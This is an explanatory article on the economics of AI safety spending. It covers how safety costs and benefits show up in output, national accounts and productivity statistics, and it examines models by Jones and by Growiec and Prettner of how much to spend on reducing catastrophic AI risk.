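# Does spending on AI safety reduce output now or raise productive capacity later?

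## AI safety spending and the ways it can change output

AI safety spending is the money, computing power and working time that companies, governments and donors devote to making artificial intelligence systems behave as intended and to limiting the harm when they do not. Economists disagree about what kind of spending this is. Some compare it to an insurance premium, because people consume a little less to make a catastrophe less likely. Others study how it takes computing power away from customers or from research that makes AI models more capable. Still others treat it like quality control in a factory, because buyers can use only the output they can rely on.

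The spending covers different activities. Safety researchers look for methods that will work on many systems, such as ways of reading a model's internal computations (interpretability). Reliability training adjusts a particular model so that it makes fewer errors and follows instructions more closely. One well-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. Testing includes measuring what a model can do and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Security work keeps outsiders from stealing or misusing a model, and keeps the model inside the computer systems its operators assigned. Finally, some checks take place while a system is in use. For example, software may screen requests and answers, or an employee may read an AI-written contract before anyone signs it.

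AI safety work competes with other uses of the same people and machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes how AI companies use their data centres for research, training (fitting a new model) and inference (running a finished model). A company cannot sell the chip time it uses for safety experiments.

### Output, investment and the production frontier

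Output is what a firm or an economy produces in a given period. Consumption is the part that households use up, such as a loaf of bread, and investment is the part that helps produce later output, such as a baker's new oven.

The production frontier is the most that an economy can produce of one thing for each amount of another, given its present resources and knowledge. Suppose a company owns 100 identical machines. It can serve customers with 95 and run safety tests on 5, or serve customers with 90 and test on 10. Switching from the first split to the second is a move along the frontier, because the company does more testing but serves fewer customers. A shift of the frontier is a lasting change that makes more output possible from the same resources, such as a new method that does on 5 machines the testing that used to take 10. A company is inside its frontier if it could get more of everything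 it wants by using the same machines differently.

### Resources moved, losses avoided and output made usable

Safety spending always moves resources from some other use, and the loss is immediate and fairly easy to see. It may include the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money given up to make a system behave as intended.

One of two possible returns on safety spending is avoided loss, meaning future output or lives saved because an accident or catastrophe has become less likely. For example, a hypothetical economy produces 57 units a year and faces a 2 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that ends all production. On average, it can expect 50 years of output, or 2,850 units. If extra safety spending costs 3 units a year and halves the risk, the economy produces only 54 units a year but can expect 100 years of output, or 5,400 units. These totals do not discount future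 output. In each year without a catastrophe, however, the statistics show the fall from 57 to 54 but not the losses avoided, so even very valuable protection can look like a pure cost while it works.

The other return on AI safety spending is an increase in usable output, meaning the output of AI systems that is reliable enough to use or sell. This return doesn't depend on preventing a catastrophe. If a law firm discards four in ten AI-drafted contracts because they contain errors, lowering the error rate gives it more usable contracts this year.

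### A worked example of usable output

The following figures are an illustration and not an estimate. Let *s* be the share of resources that a company spends on safety, and *d* the share of its AI output that people can rely on. If the remaining resources would produce 100 units at full use, then

usable output = 100 × (1 − *s*) × *d*.

The table shows what happens when the company raises *s* from 5 to 10 percent for one year and then goes back to 5 percent, keeping what it has learned.

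| | *s* | *d* | Usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system, at the start | 5% | 0.60 | 57.0 |
| Unreliable system, more safety spending | 10% | 0.70 | 63.0 |
| Unreliable system, spending back down, knowledge kept | 5% | 0.70 | 66.5 |
| Reliable system, at the start | 5% | 0.90 | 85.5 |
| Reliable system, more safety spending | 10% | 0.92 | 82.8 |
| Reliable system, spending back down, knowledge kept | 5% | 0.92 | 87.4 |

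The same increase in spending raises usable output from 57 to 63 in one company and lowers it from 85.5 to 82.8 in the other. Output rises only if the new (1 − *s*) × *d* exceeds the old one, so the reliable share, *d*, must grow to more than 0.95 / 0.90 times its old value, an increase of about 5.6 percent. The company with the unreliable system has to raise *d* from 0.60 to above about 0.633, which it does easily. The company with the reliable system would have to raise it from 0.90 to above 0.95, but it reaches only 0.92.

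Because *d* cannot exceed 1, a company whose *d* is already above roughly 0.947 cannot increase its usable output in the same year by raising safety spending from 5 to 10 percent, however good the safety work is. It might still want to spend the money to avoid losses.

The formula gives an unreliable answer a value of zero, but a wrong answer may do damage if someone acts on it. The formula also assumes that users can tell which answers to trust. If 70 percent of a system's answers are correct but nobody knows which ones, a careful user may have to check them all, and the effort of verification (checking whether the system did what was intended) reduces the gain.

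### Knowledge that lasts and checks that recur

The effect of extra safety spending on output depends largely on what remains when the spending stops. In the table, the unreliable system keeps its reliable share of 0.70 after the company cuts safety spending back to 5 percent. Usable output is then 66.5, up from 57 with the same resources and the same split. The frontier has shifted because of safety knowledge, a durable stock of methods and findings that makes later systems safer without being paid for again.

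Suppose instead that the company got from 0.60 to 0.70 by hiring reviewers to catch errors. It can get 63 units for as long as it pays them, and it falls back to 57 when it stops. Hiring them may be a very good decision. But if the company could have had 63 units all along, it was operating inside its frontier, and the reviewers brought it up to the frontier without moving the frontier outward.

Spending that fails the break-even test can still raise total output over time if its effect lasts. The company with the reliable system loses 2.7 units in the year of higher spending. If the knowledge lasts, the company produces 87.4 units a year once spending returns to the lower rate, up from 85.5. This gain of 1.9 units a year makes up the loss before the end of the second year of lower spending. If the company had bought a recurring check with the same effect, it would lose 2.7 units every year.

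Safety knowledge can also become outdated, because a method that works on today's models may fail on the next generation. If the unreliable system's reliable share fell back from 0.70 by 0.02 a year, the gain over the original 57 units would shrink from 9.5 units in the first year after the spending to 1.9 in the fifth, and would be zero after that. The total gain of 28.5 units is still worth having, but it is much less than a permanent gain of 9.5 units a year.

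### How accountants record the spending

In the national accounts, the statistics from which governments calculate gross domestic product (GDP), statisticians draw a similar line between things that last and things that producers use up. The international rulebook for these accounts, the System of National Accounts (SNA), had a major revision in 2025. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the new edition, defines a fixed asset as something that producers use repeatedly or continuously in production for more than one year. Research and development counts as investment in fixed assets, and so does software, which in the draft includes AI systems.

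Running costs count as intermediate consumption, the SNA's term for goods and services that a producer buys and uses up in making its own output. Statisticians subtract intermediate consumption from output to find the producer's contribution to GDP. The IMF's *Clarifications on the distinction between maintenance and capital repairs for intangible assets* classifies spending on existing software, data and research as investment if it improves the asset or extends its working life, and as intermediate consumption if it only maintains the asset.

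Under these rules, a new interpretability method that a company will use for several years is an investment. Outside monitoring services, yearly compliance audits and the wages of the company's own monitoring staff are running costs. However, statisticians do not subtract wages when calculating a producer's contribution to GDP.

The effect of safety spending on GDP depends on whether it is counted as a purchased input or as investment. Take a company that sells AI services for 1,000 and spends 100 on safety. If it buys monitoring from another firm, it contributes 900 to GDP and the monitoring firm contributes 100, for a total of 1,000. If its own researchers spend the 100 on developing a durable method, statisticians add 100 of investment to the company's output, and GDP is 1,100. Where research has no market price, statisticians value it at what it cost, including unsuccessful projects.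 They therefore record a failed safety programme at the same value as a successful one that cost the same.

Statisticians would normally count reliability training as part of the cost of the AI system, and so as investment. But a model that its developer expects to retire within a year does not qualify as a fixed asset. A company's published safety research may not count as an asset either, because under the draft chapter an intellectual property product remains one only while its owner can profit from controlling it. If the company's findings help its rivals, statisticians record the benefit only if it has a monetary effect they can quantify. By contrast, the SNA text in the IMF's note treats freely available research by governments and non-profit bodies as a fixed asset if it benefits society at large. The skills of trained safety staff do not count as an asset because the SNA leaves out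 human capital.

Something can count as an asset without raising output. The United Nations draft also lists sea walls and flood barriers as assets, along with certain ballistic missiles, because the missiles provide a continuing service of deterrence. Protective spending can therefore count as investment in the statistics even when its whole return is avoided loss.

Treating research as investment is fairly new. The 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA) was the first to require it, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Deriving Capital Measures of Intellectual Property Products*. Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, classed research and development as intermediate consumption until 2014. The United States made the change in 2013, and the personal essay *On the BEA, §174, and the balance sheet* puts the resulting increase at roughly 2.5 percent of GDP, with no change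 in what Americans had produced.

Company accounts follow different rules again. US companies generally have to charge research and development to the year in which they spend the money, so a safety method that will be used for a decade reduces this year's profit just as a monitoring bill does. Firms that adopt AI face a similar problem. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that these firms are spending as much on software and reorganising work as on AI hardware, Semafor reported in May 2026. Firms usually record this spending as a cost rather than an investment, which hides gains in productivity.

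### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out in *The Productivity J-Curve* how such gaps in the records affect measured productivity. They studied general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and now AI, which spread through the whole economy and keep improving. To use one, a firm has to buy equipment, redesign its processes and train its workers. The redesign and training create lasting value, but most of it never appears on a balance sheet.

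Economists usually measure productivity growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, or how much better the economy has become at turning inputs into output. An unrecorded asset distorts this measure. Productivity looks too low while firms are building the asset, because it is missing from their output, and too high once they are using it, because it is missing from their inputs.

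In an invented example, a firm has 100 units of labour and equipment every year. In year 2, it uses 10 of them to develop reliable ways of working with AI. From year 3 on, those methods add 5 units a year to its sales, and they do not wear out.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sales | 100 | 90 | 105 | 105 |
| Recorded productivity (sales ÷ inputs) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
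| Unrecorded asset built | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrecorded service from the asset | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Productivity with the asset counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent in year 2 and rises by almost 17 percent in year 3, although the firm was equally efficient throughout. By year 4 recorded growth returns to its true value of zero. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' model, the mismeasurement also disappears once investment and the stock of assets have settled down. This can take a long time, and they cite historical work on electrification, where factories needed about a generation to find new layouts.

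Productivity should dip at first whether a firm's safety spending builds durable knowledge or adds a permanent cost. If the firm had put the 10 units into a recurring check that customers would not pay extra for, it would also have sold 90 units in year 2, and it would have kept selling 90 in later years. Only output in those later years can distinguish the two cases. Even then, a method whose whole value lies in preventing catastrophe would produce the dip without the recovery.

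Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate the size of hidden assets. They attribute part of the gap between a firm's market value and the replacement cost of its recorded assets to assets that the books omit. In a later version of the working paper, they applied this method to computer hardware and software and estimated that US productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The 2021 journal version keeps the second figure. They found that the effects of AI-related assets were small but growing. The method would miss most of the value of safety work that protects people other than the firm's owners, because a share price reflects what the owners expect to receive.

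The way spending is recorded can change measured growth and productivity. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* recalculates the US national accounts, counting the data that organisations compile for their own use as an investment instead of an expense. With this change, measured economic growth between 2002 and 2024 was about 0.07 percentage points a year higher, while measured productivity was slightly lower because part of the apparent gain in efficiency was the return on data. If statisticians recorded safety methods separately, some apparent gains in AI productivity might likewise turn out to be the return on earlier safety spending.

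Carollo and colleagues judge that AI had only a small effect on aggregate US productivity up to mid-2026, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI. This fits the early part of a J-curve, but it also fits a rival explanation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, that the technology's promise is unfounded.

### How much is spent on AI safety

No official figure exists for spending on AI safety. American businesses invested $844 billion in research and development in 2025, according to BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026), but that series has no separate line for AI safety. The OECD's *Investment* notes that even AI investment as a whole lacks a standard definition, and the organisation does not expect data compiled under the 2025 rules for enough countries before about 2030.

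Philanthropy is the best documented part of AI safety spending. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists the main donors with their giving in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest, with $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026. The entries total roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives through another.

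There is only a rough guess for spending from the other sources. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts worldwide safety spending in 2025 at $0.7 to $1.25 billion, including $400 to $700 million for AI companies' internal work and $100 to $200 million from government. Its figure for philanthropy, $150 to $250 million, is less than half of the funder bulletin's total. Using the bulletin's figure instead would raise the worldwide total to about $1.1 to $1.55 billion. The companies' share is the most important figure but also the least reliable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that, in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of computing expenditure went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure covers capability research as well as safety.

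These amounts are tiny next to the sums going into AI itself. Semafor puts 2025 spending on data centres and other infrastructure at $400 billion, so safety spending that year was perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 percent as large. Goldman Sachs projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, and the expected philanthropic giving is less than 0.2 percent of that. Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated how much money should go from the AI race to safety research, and Gilson (2026) describes the resulting amounts as very large.

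A wider definition of safety spending would change the ratios. The EA Crux Project's estimate for companies includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model both safer and a better product, and there is no agreed rule for dividing its cost between the two. The estimates also exclude what customers spend. For example, when an engineer checks code that an AI system wrote, her employer is paying for verification but records the cost as ordinary wages.

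## Safety as consumption given up to lower the risk of catastrophe

Some economists argue that the United States should spend more than a hundred times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2025, even if the spending never makes the economy more productive. In their models, people give up some consumption to reduce the chance that AI kills them, much as a car buyer pays extra for airbags.

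### What a lower risk of death is worth

The argument starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will spend on small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. Platypus Economics, an economist's newsletter, applies this to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, far less than the roughly $10 million US agencies use to assess safety rules, so airbags are well worth the money.

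*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies a value of $10 million per life to the risk from AI. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000. The amount can exceed a year's GDP because a person who survives keeps all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger lasts two decades, Jones reasons, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

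A risk of about 1 percent, ordinary self-interest and some effective way of lowering the risk are enough to support this argument, even without concern for future generations. Many AI researchers put the risk higher. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them cited by Jones, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

The $10 million figure comes from small risks to individuals, and applying it to extinction extrapolates far beyond them. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk. On the other hand, extinction may be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that humanity can make up for individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction, which may be a reason to accept less of that risk.

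### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent cut back their economic activity enough to lower GDP by nearly 4 percent. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI is at least as large over "the next decade or two", according to Jones's published chapter (the March 2025 draft has "the next decade"). Comparable spending might therefore be worthwhile.

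Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. In an earlier study, he and two co-authors estimated that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming the virus killed 0.44 percent of people. The comparison also depends heavily on how long the loss lasts. A one-time loss of 4 percent of GDP against a 0.3 percent risk is proportionate to losing about 13 percent of one year's GDP against a 1 percent risk, or 1.3 percent a year if the loss is spread over ten years.

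The 0.3 percent also reflects deaths that happened despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure their benefit, which depends on how many more people would have died without them. People who stayed at home also lowered their own risk immediately. No one can escape an AI catastrophe that way, so the pandemic is weak evidence of what people would pay for research with an uncertain result.

### Jones's model

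In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk from AI, *x*. At the end of a period of *T* years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If people survive, the danger is over and they consume all their later income. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* = *y* − *x*.

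Here u(*c*) is the utility, or satisfaction, that the person gets from consumption during the period. *V* is the utility of the rest of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it comes later.

One more dollar for mitigation is one dollar less for consumption, which costs u′(*c*), the utility of the last dollar consumed. The extra dollar also lowers the risk by −δ′(*x*), and this reduction is worth −δ′(*x*)β*V*. The person should keep spending until the cost and the benefit are equal:

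u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

This is the model's first-order condition. If the first dollar's cost is greater than its benefit, the best choice is to spend nothing.

To find the share of income to spend, *s* = *x*/*y*, multiply both sides by *x* and divide them by u′(*c*)*c*. The left side becomes *x*/*c*, which equals *s*/(1 − *s*). Multiplying and dividing the right side by δ(*x*) then gives

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [−δ′(*x*)*x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [β*V*/(u′(*c*)*c*)].

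The ratio of mitigation spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of that spending, times the risk, times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

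For a rough estimate, Jones assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, for example from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The result is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so *s* is also about 1.8 percent of income. In his January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least this much, but by March he wrote only that it "could be optimal". The 0.01 isn't a safe minimum, because effectiveness depends on how much people already spend. When they spend almost nothing, an increase of 1 percent is a trivial sum and hardly changes the risk.

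### From the rough estimate to 15.8 percent of GDP

For a fuller answer, Jones assumes a particular relation between spending and risk:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Even unlimited spending can remove only a share φ of it. *N* is the number of people who contribute, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as they spend more. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

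| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger has passed, *T* | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625 percent, because each equal sum removes the same fraction of the risk that spending can still remove.

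The utility function is u(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where the constant ū helps set how much being alive is worth and θ determines how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. Jones sets θ = 2, so an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. He discounts the future by about 1 percent a year and gives future generations no weight.

Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Discounting reduces this to about 122. With period income set to 1, α*N* is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93, and the first-order condition becomes

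e^(6.93*x*) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − *x*)².

Both sides equal about 3.0 when *x* is 0.158, so the model's solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. This spending would eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a total risk of 0.67 percent.

The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent or if a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. More effective spending can raise or lower the best share. If a year's GDP eliminates only 20 percent of the removable risk, the share is 7.2 percent because money achieves little. If it eliminates 80 percent, the share is 12.5 percent, which is lower than in the baseline because less money is needed to eliminate most of the removable risk.

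Jones then drew 10 million random combinations from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. In 33.1 percent, the best choice was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, but he concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

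Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a news item from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. He wrote the paper before the move, according to Platypus Economics.

### Counting the cost of all ten years

Jones's baseline result in the March draft has inconsistent units, because it counts the effect of ten years of spending on the risk but subtracts the cost of only one year. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's income. But spending 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's income, and it eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. Each person would give up about $88,000 of consumption to lower the chance of death by a third of a percentage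 point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

Counting the lost consumption in every year of the decade divides the value of life in Jones's equation by ten. The rough estimate then falls from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $54 billion in the United States. The fuller model's results change more sharply, as the following table shows.

| Risk with no spending | Best share of GDP, one year's cost counted | Best share of GDP, ten years' cost counted |
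|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The first three figures in the middle column are Jones's, and the others come from solving the same equations with his remaining baseline values. The right-hand column ignores discounting within the decade, but including it would change the figures only slightly. With the full cost counted, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and the best level of spending would also be zero in most of the simulated cases.

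A large budget can still be justified on stronger premises, such as a higher risk. If the risk is 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians, the corrected model supports spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. However, Jones gives no time limit for the survey estimates, while his model requires the risk over a single decade. Another possible premise is that people not yet born matter too. When Jones also counts one future generation as large as the present population, his answer rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. With ten years of cost counted, the same case gives about 4.9 percent, even at a risk of 1 percent.

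### How much risk a dollar removes

Jones's baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP on mitigation would eliminate 50 percent of the removable risk (ξ = 0.5). With the full cost counted, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety. It would just pay for itself if ξ were 0.81. The decision therefore depends heavily on ξ, but no measurement supports either value. Researchers can count the lives that airbags save by comparing crashes, but they have no record of AI catastrophes with and without safety spending. Jones tries almost every possible value of ξ in his simulations.

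Nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety, so it is hard to guess what effect that would have. Jones's formula uses a guess about that effect to determine the value of much smaller sums. In the baseline, the first $100 billion is almost exactly as effective per dollar as the next trillion. But a small research field may have cheap, promising projects that nobody has funded, in which case the first billions would do much more good than later ones. It is also possible that no amount of money would produce the missing ideas.

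In slides from August 2025, Jones called a smaller budget, a third of 1 percent of GDP or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify." That would cost about $300 per American for one year. At $10 million a life, the spending would be justified if it lowered each person's risk of death by at least 3 in 100,000, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. Jones's baseline formula implies a reduction of about 1 in 100,000, which is too little to justify it. But if $100 billion eliminated 1 percent of the removable risk, the reduction would be 5 in 100,000, which is enough.

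The $100 billion is at least 60 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2025, so one could reasonably expect it to have that effect. The test also ignores the added safety for people outside the United States. The case for spending $100 billion is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 15.8 percent of GDP, although it depends on a guess about what the money would achieve. Jones ends the slides by asking which mitigation strategies are effective, and he told Gilson that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

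### The price of removing the risk altogether

Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption humanity would give up to eliminate the risk completely, which avoids the question of how effective safety spending is. They imagine a benevolent planner who acts for everyone when AI takes over the most important decisions. If all goes well, AI pursues human goals and consumption grows by 30 percent a year for ever. If it goes badly, humans die out, either immediately or later. The "acceptable price" is the share of consumption that the planner could give up every year, for ever, to eliminate the risk and still be as well off as with it.

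With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the planner would pay

- 92 percent of yearly consumption to avoid certain extinction in 100 years,
- 87.5 percent to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and
- 93.9 percent to avoid that same chance together with a further 10 percent chance, if humanity survives the takeover, of extinction 50 years later.

For American consumption in 2023, the first of these amounts would be $17.3 trillion a year, or 64 percent of GDP. Even if the chances in the third case are 1 percent each instead of 10, the planner would still give up about 25 percent of consumption every year.

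These prices are so high mainly because of the assumed growth. At 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, people in year 100 would consume about ten trillion times as much as at the start. Growiec and Prettner calculate the prices with logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, however rich people already are. Extinction in year 100 therefore destroys an enormous amount of future utility, even though discounting at 3 percent reduces the weight of that year to about 5 percent of its original value.

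The price of avoiding certain extinction in 100 years depends heavily on the growth and discount rates. The table gives this price, as a share of yearly consumption, for other values of the two rates.

| Growth in consumption | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | over 99.9% | 58% | 11% |
| 10% a year | over 99.9% | 70% | 14% |
| 30% a year | over 99.9% | 92% | 27% |

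Raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent cuts the price from 92 to 27 percent of consumption, with the danger unchanged. The price is less sensitive to the discount rate when extinction might be immediate. For the 10 percent chance of extinction at the moment of takeover, the same increase cuts the price only from 87.5 to 81 percent.

Giving up 92 percent of consumption is also less severe than it sounds, because consumption in the planner's economy is growing by 30 percent a year. The remaining 8 percent would grow to equal all of today's consumption in about eight and a half years. With growth of 2 percent a year, that would take well over a century.

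Growiec and Prettner consider their choice of logarithmic utility cautious. They think it is more realistic that extra consumption loses value faster, in which case the planner would give up almost everything to avoid extinction or would prefer not to build the AI at all. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in return for the growth. In their preferred case, where extra consumption loses value faster (θ = 1.5), the highest acceptable chance is 0.28 percent. They warn that applying one standard utility function to both economic growth and human extinction is "uncharted territory".

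They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. However, an acceptable price is the most that complete safety could be worth, and nobody is offering complete safety. Someone might pay half her income to be certain of never getting cancer, but she can't work out from that how much to spend on a test that catches a few cases early. To set a budget, the planner would need to know how much risk each additional dollar removes. Jones's result depends on the same quantity, which has not been measured.

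### Income that safety cannot change

Jones takes income as given. People can spend it on consumption or safety, but neither makes them more productive. Growiec and Prettner likewise fix the growth rate in advance. Both models therefore assume that safety spending cannot raise output. Jones's typical person moves along the production frontier, choosing more safety and less consumption.

The return on this spending is the decades of consumption that extinction would have prevented, which can be far larger than any plausible gain in productivity. But if humanity survives, GDP follows the same path after the danger has passed whether people spent heavily on safety or were lucky.

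The assumption of fixed income could make safety look too expensive. In the corrected baseline, a dollar of mitigation costs a dollar of consumption and lowers risk by an amount worth 42 cents, so it isn't worth spending. If the same work also made AI systems more reliable, and customers gained more than 58 cents' worth of usable output from it, the dollar would be worth spending even at a risk of 1 percent. Some safety work, such as reliability training, plausibly has both benefits, but other work, such as guarding a model against theft, may have very little effect on output.

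Jones assumes that people pay for safety out of income that doesn't depend on how much they spend on it, and that AI development continues as before. These assumptions can leave out part of the cost of safety. If the most effective way to lower the risk is to develop AI more slowly, people also lose some of the future income that faster progress would have brought. Jones examined that cost in papers from 2016 and 2024.

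## Slower growth as the price of safety

Slower growth reduces output only a little at first but much more later, because the loss compounds. Spending an extra 1 percent of output on safety takes the same share every year, whereas growing by 1 percent a year instead of 2 leaves an economy producing 39 percent less after 50 years. Economists disagree about when safety is worth that loss, and about whether slower growth makes people safer at all.

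### Why richer people accept less risk

Jones compared research to Russian roulette in *Life and Growth* (2013; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016). In the paper's simplest model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction *g*, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills that generation. Without research, consumption stays the same and nobody is in danger.

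For small risks, research is worthwhile if

*g* > π × *v*(*c*), where *v*(*c*) = u(*c*)/(u′(*c*)*c*).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the gain from research, and the right side is the chance of dying times the loss from dying.

The higher θ is, the faster extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the faster *v* rises. With logarithmic utility, θ is 1. With θ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling. The table compares these two cases for research that raises consumption by 2 percent. Both cases use the figure in Jones's later work on AI, that at today's average US consumption a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

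| Consumption relative to today | Value of a year of life, θ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, θ = 1 | Value of a year of life, θ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.33% | 6 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 0.30% | 13 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.27% | 27 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.24% | 69 | 0.03% |

With θ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest utility that any amount of consumption could provide. Someone ten times richer gains very little from another 2 percent of consumption, and accepts less than a tenth of the risk that the average American would accept for it. If the risk of research stays constant, people eventually stop doing research both with θ = 2 and with logarithmic utility, but much later with logarithmic utility. If θ is below 1, the value of life stays in proportion to consumption, and growth can continue forever.

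### Research that saves lives

In Jones's fuller model, researchers can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives, such as new drugs and airbags. Workers turn both kinds of ideas into goods. The death rate falls by β percent when the supply of life-saving goods per person rises by 1 percent. Jones assumes that both kinds of research are equally productive.

The best ratio of workers making life-saving goods to workers making consumption goods equals β times the death rate times the value of a life relative to consumption. As the economy grows, the death rate falls and the relative value of a life rises. If θ − 1 is greater than β, this value rises faster than the death rate falls, and society should move an ever larger share of its workers and researchers into safety. If θ − 1 is less than β, it should move them into consumption.

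Suppose that both kinds of goods could grow by 2 percent a year if the shares of workers and researchers stayed fixed, and that β is 0.25. With a mid-range value for research productivity, Jones's formulas give the following long-run results.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and researchers move into | consumption | safety |
| Growth of consumption | 2.0% a year | 1.0% a year |
| Growth of life-saving goods | 1.3% a year | 2.0% a year |

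For the values of θ and β that Jones considers plausible, consumption grows at 33 to 79 percent of the rate it could reach. However, GDP per person doesn't slow down in the long run, because GDP includes life-saving goods. The production frontier keeps moving outward, but further toward safety than toward consumption.

Some evidence supports a shift of this kind. Jones reports that health research rose from about 7 percent of US research and development in 1960 to around 25 percent in 2007. Two studies that followed the value of life over time found it rising about twice as fast as income, which implies a θ of about 2. But a review comparing many studies found that it rises proportionally less than income, which implies a θ below 1. Jones acknowledges that health research may have grown for other reasons and that health spending includes cosmetic surgery. Medical research is also an uncertain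 guide to AI safety, because doctors can observe whether a drug saves lives.

### Faster growth with a chance of extinction

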